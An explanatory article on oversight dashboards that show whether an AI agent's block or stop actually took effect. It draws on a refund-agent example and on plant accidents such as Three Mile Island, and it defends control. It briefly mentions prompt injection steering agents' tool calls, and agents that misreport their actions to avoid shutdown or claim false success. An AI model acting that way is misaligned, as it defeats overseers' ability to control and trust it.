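# Oversight dashboards for AI agents that show verified, not merely commanded, safety states

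## What a safety status on a dashboard can mean

An oversight dashboard for AI agents is a screen where a person can watch agents work and order them blocked, paused or stopped. After an order, the screen shows a status such as "Blocked" or "Agent stopped". Most readers will take this to mean that the agent can no longer do what the order was meant to prevent. But the software may show the status on much weaker evidence, sometimes only that somebody pressed a button. Industrial plants had this problem long before AI agents existed, most famously at Three Mile Island in 1979, where an indicator light showed that a valve had been ordered closed while the valve was still open. Direct experiments on dashboards for AI agents appear to be scarce, so much of the evidence comes from plants and from laboratory studies of other automation.

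### Agents, tool calls and enforcement points

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by choosing what to do next and acting through tools, such as a web search or a file reader (Shaw, *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, 2026). Each request to a tool is a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its arguments. For a refund, the tool might be a company's payment service and the arguments an order number and an amount. Agents can run for long stretches without anyone stepping in. Some also create helper agents for parts of a task, as noted in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from four other countries.

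An agent reads text that strangers wrote, and a hidden instruction in a web page or an email can steer it into making a tool call its owner never wanted. Operators therefore want an enforcement point, a component between the agent and the action that can prevent the action. An instruction to the agent is not an enforcement point. Telling an agent in its prompt never to send email makes email less likely, but *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that no mechanism stops the email if the agent proposes one anyway. A "Block" button that only adds a sentence to the agent's instructions has the same weakness.

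Shaw lists four common places for the check: a wrapper inside the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. A credential service can also serve as the check by withdrawing the agent's sign-in key, as can an operating system by refusing to run the command. The location determines what information the check receives. In the system Shaw studied, the wrapper receives every argument of a call but not the network destination, while the proxy receives the destination but only part of the rest.

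Even a component in the right place may not be preventing anything. Shaw's system has an "observe" mode, which evaluates the policy and records a denial but lets the action proceed. Operators use this mode to test a policy without disrupting anyone's work, but the log can then contain a denial for a payment that went through.

### What the dashboard is for

As agents carry out longer chains of steps, people can no longer approve every action by hand. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at chosen points instead, and asks developers to build interfaces that support them. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) envisages a central dashboard through which an organisation manages thousands of agents at once.

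*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a working screen for watching and steering several long-running AI agents. In a controlled study, its users found key elements in the agents' records 38% faster. This result concerns reading speed and doesn't show whether a status on the screen is true.

Stop controls are common but not universal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had none despite running autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The counts are based on documentation, so they don't show what happens when someone uses the controls.

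Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. To intervene, people must be able to recognise that action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The status shown after an operator issues a block matters for both requirements, because it is how the operator learns whether the block had any effect.

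It is hard to say how far people would question such a status. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, about supervising software agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. The sample is small and tests are not safety statuses, but a dashboard seems likely to encourage the same habit of accepting a convenient signal without checking what it stands for.

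### One block, four states

In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent issue refunds to customers. At 10:00:00 an operator who thinks the latest refunds look wrong presses "Block payments", and the screen changes to "Blocked". At 10:00:01 a gateway between the agent and the payment service reports that it has accepted the block command. At 10:00:04 two refunds go out that were already in a queue when the operator pressed the button. The company can also read the payment provider's ledger.

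The *commanded state* is the state that someone or something has ordered, whether or not it has taken effect. Here it is "payments blocked" from 10:00:00 onwards, whether or not any money moves. Screens that display settings show the commanded state. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, the documentation for a gateway that filters agents' traffic, notes that a disabled guardrail keeps its configuration but skips evaluation. A list of configured guardrails would therefore look much the same whether or not they were running.

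Cancellation in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, also leaves the sender with little more than the commanded state. The sender issues a notice and doesn't wait for a reply, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls "fire and forget". The notice may arrive after the work has finished, and a server may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. A server that complies should not respond to the cancelled request. If a response arrives anyway, the sender should ignore it, although it might be the only sign that the work was completed. The protocol advises interface designers to indicate when someone has *requested* a cancellation, which is appropriate because the sender may not know whether the work stopped.

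In an *acknowledged state*, the receiving component has replied that it accepted the order but has given no evidence that the order took effect. On the web, the standard reply of this kind is status code 202. Under its current definition, which dates from June 2022, the code means that a server has accepted a request for processing but has not completed it, according to *HTTP status code 202 Accepted*. http.dev's *202 Accepted* adds that the request may never be fulfilled. Because 202 is classed as a success code, a programmer who sets the label to "Blocked" on any success code may unknowingly display it for an order that has only been acknowledged.

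A *verified state* rests on evidence of the effect that comes from neither the command nor the agent's own report. An *independent check* supplies that evidence by observing the outcome through a channel that can show a different result from the command channel. In the refund case, the ledger can serve as this check because it lists payments regardless of what the gateway replied. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other. An honest mistake can also produce a *false success*, an agent's claim to have completed something that the state of the system contradicts. The emergency-stop criterion in *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, requires that a person can halt the agent quickly and that the halt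 actually stops the ongoing work.

The state is *unknown* when there is no recent enough evidence either way. A check that found payments stopped at 10:05 is weak evidence at noon. The age beyond which a confirmation no longer counts is its *freshness limit*. An unknown state does not imply failure, because the block may be working even if nobody has checked recently.

| Time | Commanded state | Acknowledged state | What the evidence supports |
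|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Payments blocked | No reply yet | Unknown |
| 10:00:01 | Payments blocked | Gateway has accepted the block | Unknown |
| 10:00:04 | Payments blocked | Gateway has accepted the block | Verified: two refunds have gone out since the order |
| After 10:00:04 | Payments blocked | Gateway has accepted the block | Unknown, until a check shows that further refunds cannot go out |

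The entry for 10:00:04 assumes that the dashboard reads the ledger immediately. If it could not reach the ledger, the entry should still be "Unknown". The entry also shows that a verified state can differ from the commanded one, since the ledger confirms that money is still moving at that moment. The last row is cautious because seeing no new refunds in the ledger is weak evidence that the gateway is holding the agent back. The agent may have no refunds to issue.

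The operator in the example saw only the word "Blocked", which could mean the commanded, the acknowledged or the verified state. The word was accurate at 10:00:00 if it meant that the order had been given, and at 10:00:01 if it meant that the gateway had acknowledged it. An operator in a hurry will probably read it as the verified state, but no evidence supported that reading at either time, and it was false at 10:00:04. A display that shows a protection as in effect when it is not gives *false assurance*.

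### Whether the order was right, whether it worked, and whether the screen is truthful

The refund case raises three questions that are easily confused: whether blocking payments was the right command, whether the block took effect, and whether the screen shows that effect accurately.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. If the refunds were proper and the operator panicked, the order was a mistake, but a screen that showed two refunds going out at 10:00:04 would still have been accurate. If the order was right but failed, and the screen showed the failure, the operator at least knows to call the payment provider and try to recover the money. If the screen reads "Blocked" after the same failure, the operator has no reason to call anybody.

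System-safety engineers make similar distinctions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, separates unsafe commands from commands that the system carries out badly or not at all. It lists missing or misleading feedback among the causes of unsafe commands. One common flaw is to assume that earlier commands took effect, especially where no feedback exists to show whether they did. In the handbook's worked example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller may fail to brake because it wrongly registers its previous command as having worked and the aircraft as already slowing. An operator who reads "Blocked" and turns to other work is also assuming that a command took effect. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends STPA for AI agents.

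Whether the block took effect depends on what it was supposed to cover, which a one-word status doesn't show. If "Block payments" means that the gateway accepts no new refund requests, the block may have worked at once, and the two queued refunds fell outside it. If it means that no money leaves the company, which is surely what the operator intended, the block failed.

Real products have the same ambiguity. Microsoft describes blocking an agent in its Microsoft 365 admin center as preventing anyone in the organisation from using it. Further down the same page, it says that blocking agents built in two of its other products, SharePoint and Foundry, affects only their availability in Copilot Chat. An administrator who remembers only the general description could believe these agents are blocked much more widely than they are.

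"Stop" is no clearer, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs an agent's model and tools, examines what the word means for tools that are already running, open requests for approval and helper agents, among other things. The study reports testing that no new tool starts after the harness accepts a stop, but leaves unsettled whether the model later receives only true information about what happened. The second question is separate from the first, because in one recorded case a stop that closed a request for approval reached the model as a denial with an instruction not to retry.

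Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds the same simplification in law. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and Perez objects that this wording treats stopping as binary. When an agent is halted at one site, the activity may continue elsewhere, and effects already produced persist, as the two refunds would.

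A signal can be correct and still mislead. The *STPA Handbook* mentions a wheel-speed sensor that reads zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still moving. The reading is correct for the wheels but badly wrong as a measure of the aircraft's speed. Similarly, "Blocked" at 10:00:04 is correct about the order but can mislead an operator about its effect. A status should therefore count as truthful only if the evidence supports what an operator will conclude from it about the effect.

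That test applies to a dashboard's designer even if they have no view on whether the operator should have blocked the refunds. But the designer does need to know how a block reaches the payment system and where it can fall short, because otherwise they can't tell which check would have caught the two refunds.

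## Plant accidents in which an indicator misled operators

Operators of a large plant can't see most of the valves they open and close. They rely on lights, gauges and screens in a control room, which usually show the valves' positions correctly. In the accidents described here, the indication didn't match the valve's actual position, or the valve did the opposite of what someone had ordered. All of these accidents happened at nuclear or chemical plants, decades before AI agents existed.

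### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, high-pressure water carried heat away from the core. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top of it opened when the pressure rose too far. Powering a solenoid, a type of electromagnet, opened the valve, and cutting the power should have closed it. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could stop the flow by shutting the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

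Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators then drew less heat from the reactor's water, which warmed, expanded and raised the pressure to 2,255 pounds per square inch. The relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission, but radioactive decay kept producing about 6 percent as much heat as fission had.

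Five seconds later the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch, and the valve should have closed. It stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel indicated that the power to the valve's solenoid had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel, later told investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." He said it gave the crew no useful information.

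Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because a full system is harder to control and can be damaged. Edward Frederick, the other operator, concluded that the emergency pumps were adding too much water. About two and a half minutes after they started, he shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

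Five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor system began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level gauge rose even as the reactor lost coolant. The crew responded by draining off still more water. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons (about 121,000 litres), over a third of the system's capacity, left through the stuck valve and the drain line the operators were using.

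The operators finally shut the block valve at 6:22 a.m. It is unclear whose idea it was. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's designer at the site, recalled asking on a conference call just after 6 a.m. whether anybody had closed the valve. The plant's technical superintendent didn't know and sent someone to find out. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but he also said that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

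Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not refill the reactor, and the crew waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have stood above the water.

### How much of the accident the light explains

The same relief valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the plant added the light after that incident. According to a draft chapter from Mitchell Rogovin's inquiry for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), enclosed in a letter by Denton (1980), the valve opened on 29 March 1978 after a loss of control power, and the reactor system lost pressure. The new light took its signal from the electrical side of the valve, so it would be wrong if the valve jammed mechanically.

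The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary 28 Mar 79* lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and states that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The NRC evidently agreed, since its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* includes design changes to provide positive indication of valve position among the actions that followed the accident.

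There is a good argument that the light caused the accident. Closing the block valve was enough to stop the leak. An operator who knew that the relief valve was open would presumably have closed the block valve within minutes, and the accident would then have been a minor inconvenience for the owner.

The same would have been true if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. They cut the pumps back because of the pressurizer level, which they had learned to treat as a measure of how much water the reactor held. The light may have made that reading easier to accept, since knowing about a leak would have given them a reason to doubt it. But a rising level would still have confused these operators, who had no specific training on the dangers of water boiling in the core and had never seen high level and low pressure together, in the plant or in a simulator.

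They also had plenty of other evidence that the valve was open:

- The pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve was hot. Instruments recorded temperatures of up to 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve.
- At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, which meant a leak or a break somewhere.
- At 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge, and more water ran into the sump.
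- The pressure and temperature inside the containment building rose rapidly, and the operators turned on fans and cooling equipment.

The temperature readings had become much less useful as a warning before the accident began. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly, and the pipe normally ran hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of about 198°F and some just over 200°F, so a threshold of 200°F no longer distinguished abnormal conditions from normal ones. Another procedure called for closing the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F, and by that standard the valve should already have been shut on the morning of the accident.

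Zewe knew that the relief valve had opened, so he expected the pipe to be hot and to take some time to cool. This was reasonable if the valve had since closed, as the light suggested. The pipe temperature could have exposed the mistake, but an independent measurement doesn't help much when the person reading it has already decided what is true, as Zewe had when he assumed the valve was closed.

The operators responded more carefully to the sump water. Somebody in the neighbouring building telephoned to report a reading of more than six feet, and Frederick found the same figure on the control room computer. He did not know where the water was coming from, and it might be radioactive, so he sensibly recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the containment building. But nobody traced the water back to the relief valve.

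The emergency pumps that feed the steam generators had started, and an operator saw that they were running. He did not notice two lights correctly showing that valves on both supply lines were closed, so no water could get through. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

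### The same kind of light at Davis-Besse

An earlier incident is a partial test of how much the light mattered. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant also designed by Babcock & Wilcox. According to the draft chapter that Denton released, the operators could judge the valve's position only from the temperature at its outlet and the control power signal for its solenoid. The signal wrongly indicated that the valve was shut.

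Much of what followed happened again at Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps started after about three minutes, and the operators stopped them at about six minutes because the pressurizer level had recovered and was rising. Water in the reactor system began to boil. A disc burst on the discharge tank, and the operators attributed this to the relief valve having stayed open slightly longer than normal. They could have checked the outlet temperature, which did not depend on the solenoid, on a computer printout, but there were so many alarms that the alarm printer had fallen too far behind to be useful.

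About 22 minutes into the incident, an alarm signalled high pressure in the containment building. One operator connected the alarm with the pressure reading and the burst disc, realised the relief valve was open, and immediately shut the block valve. The crew stabilised the plant in about an hour.

A misleading light therefore did not have to delay operators for two hours. Within about 20 minutes, the Three Mile Island crew had a burst disc, a sump alarm and rising containment pressure, which was at least as much evidence as the Davis-Besse operator had. It is hard to say why the Davis-Besse operator made the connection sooner. Davis-Besse also had a great advantage regardless of what its crew did, because it was early in its life and running at only 9 percent power, so it had far less leftover heat to remove.

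Davis-Besse also revealed a problem with the operators' response, but that warning did not reach other plants. An NRC inspector, Terry Harpster, noticed that the crew had relied entirely on pressurizer level, but he was mainly concerned with the equipment and did not raise the point. At Babcock & Wilcox, the engineers Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn urged managers to revise the instructions on when to stop the emergency pumps. They and a colleague later believed that the company had sent the new guidance to the plants, but it had not. They too were relying on a commanded state, an instruction that they thought had gone out.

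Rogovin's inquiry saw a more general neglect behind this. Both the industry and the NRC had studied incidents almost entirely as hardware failures, with little interest in what the operators had seen or why they had acted as they did. A light that tracked the solenoid could easily pass such a review because its hardware was not faulty.

### Beznau, 1974

Operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland had dealt with a stuck relief valve much faster than those in the Three Mile Island accident. After that accident, in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, Ross (1979) sent US reactor owners an internal report by engineers at Westinghouse, which designed the Swiss reactor. The report reconstructs the Beznau incident almost second by second.

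At 11:20 a.m. on 20 August 1974, one of the plant's two turbines shut down. A wiring error kept the valves that should have dumped the excess steam from opening, and pressure in the reactor system rose. Both relief valves opened four seconds later. One closed after 11 seconds, but the other had broken, so pressure kept falling. The reactor shut down automatically at 11:21. Shortly after 11:23, steam that had formed in the reactor's pipes pushed the pressurizer level off the top of its scale. An operator then isolated the broken valve, and the steam collapsed.

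By verbal report, the operator closed the isolation valve two to three minutes after the shutdown. But the same reconstruction has the pressurizer level going off the scale at 11:23:14, staying there for three to five minutes, and falling rapidly after the valve was closed, so the valve may have closed nearer to six or eight minutes after the turbine failed. Even so, the crew was much quicker than those at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. METIS's *CBRN event in Switzerland on Tue 20th August 1974*, a database entry that appears to reproduce the plant's incident report, puts the water lost at 1.8 cubic metres. The loss at Three Mile Island was about 121 cubic metres.

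The draft chapter in Denton's letter states that nothing on record explains how the Swiss operators recognised the problem so quickly. The obvious explanation is that they had a better indicator, and the chapter gives some support for this, stating that Westinghouse plants had direct indication of the relief valve's position, among other indications. But this describes the company's plants in general and doesn't show that anyone at Beznau looked at the indicator that morning. According to METIS, several alarms on the tank that collected the valve's discharge led the crew to quickly assume that the tank's safety disc had burst. Those alarms might also have pointed them to the valve.

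Even "direct indication" of a valve's position can be wrong if the valve's frame breaks. At Beznau, a cast-iron frame, or yoke, joined the valve to the air-driven mechanism that moved it. The yoke snapped at a hidden flaw and rose by about 2.5 centimetres, the valve's full stroke. An indicator that compared the valve's stem with the mechanism above it could then have read "shut", because the mechanism had moved instead of the valve. It is unclear whether Beznau's indicator worked this way.

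A recommendation in the Westinghouse report, written five years before Three Mile Island, also suggests that its engineers were not satisfied with the existing indications. They had just examined a broken relief valve, and they proposed two separate alarms to tell operators whether each relief valve had opened. But they wanted to trigger the alarms with the two pressure signals that controlled the valves. The alarms would have been another display of the commanded state, sounding whenever a valve was signaled to open, whether or not it moved.

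| | Beznau, 1974 | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Westinghouse | Babcock & Wilcox | Babcock & Wilcox |
| Power at the start | 100% | 9% | 97% |
| Indication of valve position | Direct, in Westinghouse plants generally | Power to the solenoid | Power to the solenoid |
| Emergency pumps | Started after about 12 minutes, once the valve was shut | Started at about 3 minutes; operators stopped them at about 6 | Started at 2 minutes; operators cut them back at about 4½ |
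| Flow through the stuck valve ended | 2 to 3 minutes after the shutdown, by verbal report | About 22 minutes into the incident | 2 hours 22 minutes after the valve opened |

The times correspond to the quality of the indicators, but the three plants differed in too many other ways to isolate the indicators' effect. Westinghouse's training taught operators how to recognise a relief valve that was stuck open. At Three Mile Island, a pipe that was always hot had weakened one of the best clues, and no emergency feedwater reached the steam generators for the first eight minutes.

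The emergency pumps at Beznau also worked differently, starting automatically only if pressure *and* pressurizer level were both low. The steam kept the level high, so the pumps stayed off until the operator had isolated the valve and the level had dropped. The crew therefore never had to decide whether to stop the pumps. Operators at the two American plants made that decision wrongly, because their pumps were already running and a high level seemed a good reason to stop them. The Beznau arrangement was hardly safer, since somebody would have had to start the pumps by hand if nobody had recognised the stuck valve. According to a 1971 Westinghouse analysis, operators would have had about 50 minutes to do so before core damage began.

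In *Additional Precursor Event*, an NRC memorandum written in July 1979, after Three Mile Island, Lanning noted that the Beznau incident could have given insight into how the pressurizer level behaves when a relief valve fails open. Westinghouse thought the plant had responded as expected, so the NRC did not receive the report in 1974. The quick recovery probably made the incident look less interesting than it was.

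### Milford Haven, 1994

At Three Mile Island, an open valve appeared shut to operators. The opposite happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where a shut valve appeared open and operators had about five hours to discover the error before the accident.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying the others. The fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, kept running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, flammable liquid was flowing continuously into a process vessel whose outlet valve had closed because of a malfunction, while the control system showed the valve as open.

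Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare that burned off the refinery's waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. Liquid passed through a drum that should have separated it from gas, and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, ignited roughly 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they went out only on the evening of 26 July.

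Liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. A display comparing the two flows could have shown the operators that something was wrong, even without a view of the valve. HSE found that the control panel's graphics gave no such overview of the process. One screen showed a valve that seemed to be open, and an operator would have had to piece together the rest from other screens.

The operators had little time for this because alarms were arriving so fast. According to HSE's full investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every two and a half seconds, or about 25 times the rate that engineers commonly treat as the start of an alarm flood. At Three Mile Island the rush of alarms came at the start of the accident, with most of the 2 hours and 22 minutes still to come, whereas the Milford Haven operators faced it when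 they most needed to work out where the liquid was going.

The valve display was again only part of the explanation. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The last seems especially important, since operators can shut down a unit without knowing which valve is at fault. But a screen that shows all the important valves as open makes it easier to keep the unit running.

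### Pasadena, 1989

At Phillips 66's chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, a command to close a valve opened it instead. A maintenance crew was clearing blocked pipes called settling legs on a reactor that made polyethylene, a common plastic. Before opening a leg, the crew had to isolate it from the reactor, which held flammable material under high pressure. A ball valve driven by compressed air separated the two. One hose supplied the air to open the valve, and another supplied the air to close it.

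HSE's *Phillips 66, Pasadena, USA. 23rd October 1989* reports that investigators found someone had crossed the valve's air hoses, so the air that should have closed the valve opened it. At about 1 p.m. on 23 October 1989, shortly after a crew member went to the control room for help with a stubborn plug, the reactor released a cloud of flammable vapour. It ignited about two minutes later. The explosions and fires killed 23 people and injured between 130 and 300.

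HSE's account of Pasadena doesn't mention a misleading indicator, so the accident is not quite the same kind as the others. It belongs with them because a display of the command would have misled operators. A panel that lit up "closed" whenever air went to the closing side would have been wrong every time, and so would a lamp that confirmed the air had arrived, because the valve could open even when the signal and the air supply both worked as the operator intended.

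Two precautions could have prevented the release even with the hoses crossed. Site procedures required workers to disconnect the air hoses before maintenance, which would have kept the valve from moving, but nobody did this. Company and industry rules also required either two isolation valves or a blind flange, a solid plate bolted across the pipe, but the plant's own procedure relied on the single valve. With a plate in place, the crossed hoses would not have caused a release, and somebody would have found them at the next restart.

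### Three kinds of fault

These accidents contain three different faults, which call for different remedies.

At Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, the indicator light showed whether the solenoid had power, not the valve's position. The light worked as designed both times, so replacing the bulb or testing the circuit would not have helped. Such a light is correct as long as the valve responds to the command, which it nearly always does, so operators have good reason to trust it until the valve sticks. The remedy is to measure the valve's position or the flow through it. The refund operator's "Blocked" label had the same fault, because it displayed a command without confirming its effect.

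**A wrong sensor reading.** The indicator is meant to show the state of the equipment rather than the command, but its reading is false. Milford Haven is the most likely example. HSE lists the fault there under sensors as well as valves and blames inadequate maintenance of the instruments, which makes a bad reading the more probable explanation. However, HSE's statement that the control system indicated an open valve could also describe a screen that showed the opening the controller had requested. Better maintenance helps prevent wrong readings, and comparison with a second measurement that would not fail in the same way helps catch them. In the refund example, a dashboard might read the payment provider's ledger and still show the wrong state because its copy of the ledger stopped updating an hour ago.

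At Pasadena the command reached the valve but moved it the wrong way. This fault is especially dangerous because operators naturally respond to a leak by repeating the command, which keeps the valve open. An acknowledgement from the equipment provides no protection, since the equipment did carry out the command it received. A sensor on the valve would reveal the error, as would testing the command before anyone relied on it. Software can reverse a command too. If a gateway reads a list of forbidden payees as a list of permitted ones, the agent can pay anyone an operator adds to the list to block.

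The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island correctly measured the water level in the pressurizer, but the operators mistook that level for a measure of the water in the reactor. A position sensor on the relief valve would not have changed what the gauge seemed to show. To interpret the gauge correctly, the operators needed either to know that boiling can raise the level or to have a display that showed the rising level next to the falling pressure and made the combination hard to ignore.

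## How industrial plants confirm that a command took effect

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to measure a relief valve's position or the flow through it and show the result in the control room, instead of showing only whether the valve's solenoid had power. Several kinds of sensor could do this well. Keeping them accurate for decades was harder and more expensive, and some owners eventually asked the NRC to drop part of the requirement. This evidence comes from industrial plants, mostly nuclear ones, and not from AI agents.

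### The rule after Three Mile Island

An NRC task force set out the requirement in 1979, as item 2.1.3.a of NUREG-0578. Beaver Valley Unit 1's *Accident Monitoring Instrumentation* (1995), a Pennsylvania nuclear plant's request to change its licence, restates the item. For relief and safety valves, control rooms must have either a "reliable, direct-position indication" or "reliable flow indication devices downstream of these valves". A safety valve opens under pressure alone, without a command, so a light that tracked commands would not show that it had opened.

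A second report, NUREG-0737, added details in November 1980 under item II.D.3, including how well the equipment had to withstand earthquakes and accident conditions. If an indicator fell short of the standard for safety equipment, the plant also needed "backup methods of determining valve position". NRC's *Task II.D* records that the item applied to every plant with an operating licence and every applicant for one. According to *Regulatory Requirements, Acceptance Criteria, and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007), the NRC imposed it on existing plants by order and on applications pending in February 1982 through a regulation, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(xi), listed there as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

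"Direct" is a loose term here, since flow in a pipe is not the same as a valve's position. Importantly, though, none of the permitted methods takes its signal from the command.

Beaver Valley Unit 1 already had switches on the stems of its relief valves before the accident. For its safety valves, operators had only temperature sensors on the discharge pipes and readings from the tank that collected the discharge. The owner later showed that the switches could withstand earthquakes and accident conditions, and fitted acoustic detectors downstream of both kinds of valve.

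### Position, process readings and sound

The usual position sensor is a limit switch, which the valve's moving parts trip at the end of their travel. It responds quickly and leaves no doubt about which valve has moved. But it senses the movement of a stem or lever, not the opening itself, so it can miss a leak through a valve that has closed without sealing. It can also lose alignment with the valve. The US Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, cautions in its *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) that a mechanical indicator may not match the valve's position after maintenance, or even after normal use.

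Process measurements such as flow, pressure and temperature are often closer to what operators care about, and the plant may already have the instruments. But the same reading can have several causes. In one of DOE's examples, voltage on a circuit doesn't prove that a particular breaker is closed unless the circuit has no other supply. Flow through a pipe doesn't prove that a valve is fully open. At Beaver Valley Unit 1, the relief valves shared a discharge pipe that had only one temperature sensor, so operators could not tell from a hot pipe which valve had opened, and at Three Mile Island the pipe was already hot before the accident began.

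Acoustic sensors detect the noise of steam rushing through a valve. Hartman (1980), in *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position*, measured this noise for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body. The team opened six types of valve with sensors attached to the valve or its discharge pipe. One kind of sensor picked up vibrations below about 30 kilohertz, and another ultrasound between 100 and 400 kilohertz. For comparison, the team recorded background noise at two nuclear plants.

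Noise with the valve open was generally 100 to 1,000 times the level with it shut. At low frequencies, the ratio ranged from about 100 for one spring-operated valve to about 2,000 for a solenoid-operated one. The spring-operated valve opened for only about half a second, probably too briefly for full flow to develop, so its ratio is likely an underestimate. These differences are large enough for a designer to set a threshold between "shut" and "open" that ordinary plant noise is unlikely to cross.

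The team tested five of the six types on test stands, so most of these ratios compare an open valve in one place with background noise from another. The sixth was a relief valve at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The noise there overloaded the amplifiers, so the true ratio was higher than the recorded figure of about 1,000. The sensors also showed that the valve had not closed completely and was leaking, which a limit switch might well have missed.

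A sensor's position determines what it can detect. When the team moved the sensors from one valve to a point nine feet along the pipe, the low-frequency noise hardly changed, but the ultrasound fell by about 30 decibels, to roughly a thirtieth of its amplitude. A low-frequency sensor on a shared pipe could therefore detect that some valve had opened, but not which one, and Hartman notes that it would also miss a leak or a partial opening. Ultrasonic sensors placed close to each valve can tell neighbouring valves apart.

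Noise is also a poor measure of how much steam is escaping. In one test, the pressure fell by 75 percent while the noise fell by only 30 percent. And a dead acoustic sensor gives much the same reading as a working one on a closed valve, because silence is the normal reading.

### Comparing the command with the feedback

A position sensor is more useful if software compares its signal with the command, so that an operator doesn't have to notice a mismatch. Rockwell Automation's *Process Valve (PVLV)* documents a ready-made block of control software that does this for two-position valves.

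Suppose an operator orders an open valve to close, and the valve has a limit switch at each end of its travel. The valve's control block sends its output to the valve, starts timing, and sets the status to "moving". It changes the status to "closed" only when the switch at the closed end confirms the position. The block keeps the command and the feedback as separate values, so a screen can display both.

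If the confirmation doesn't come, the switches help to show what went wrong:

| What the switches show | Default time limit | Resulting alarm or fault |
|---|---|---|
| The valve has not left its original position | 15 seconds | Full stall |
| The valve has left its original position but not reached the new one | 60 seconds | Transit stall |
| An impossible combination, such as fully open and fully closed at once | None listed | Switch failure |
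| The valve reached its new position, then the confirmation disappeared | None listed | Loss of position |

Full stall and transit stall are both *discrepancy alarms*, which a system raises when the commanded and observed states still differ after a set time. The time limit is needed because the two states always differ briefly while the valve travels. A limit shorter than the travel time triggers an alarm on every normal closure, while a much longer one delays the alarm for a stuck valve.

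With a working position switch and the default limit, this logic would have raised an alarm at Three Mile Island about 15 seconds after the relief valve should have closed. It is much less certain that the operators would have noticed it among about 100 other alarms.

By default, the block also stops the valve after either kind of stall. It only raises an alarm for a loss of position, although an engineer can change this. Display designers can easily overlook loss of position, because the command succeeded and the operator has probably turned to something else. Unless the system keeps checking, the screen will go on showing a confirmation that is no longer true.

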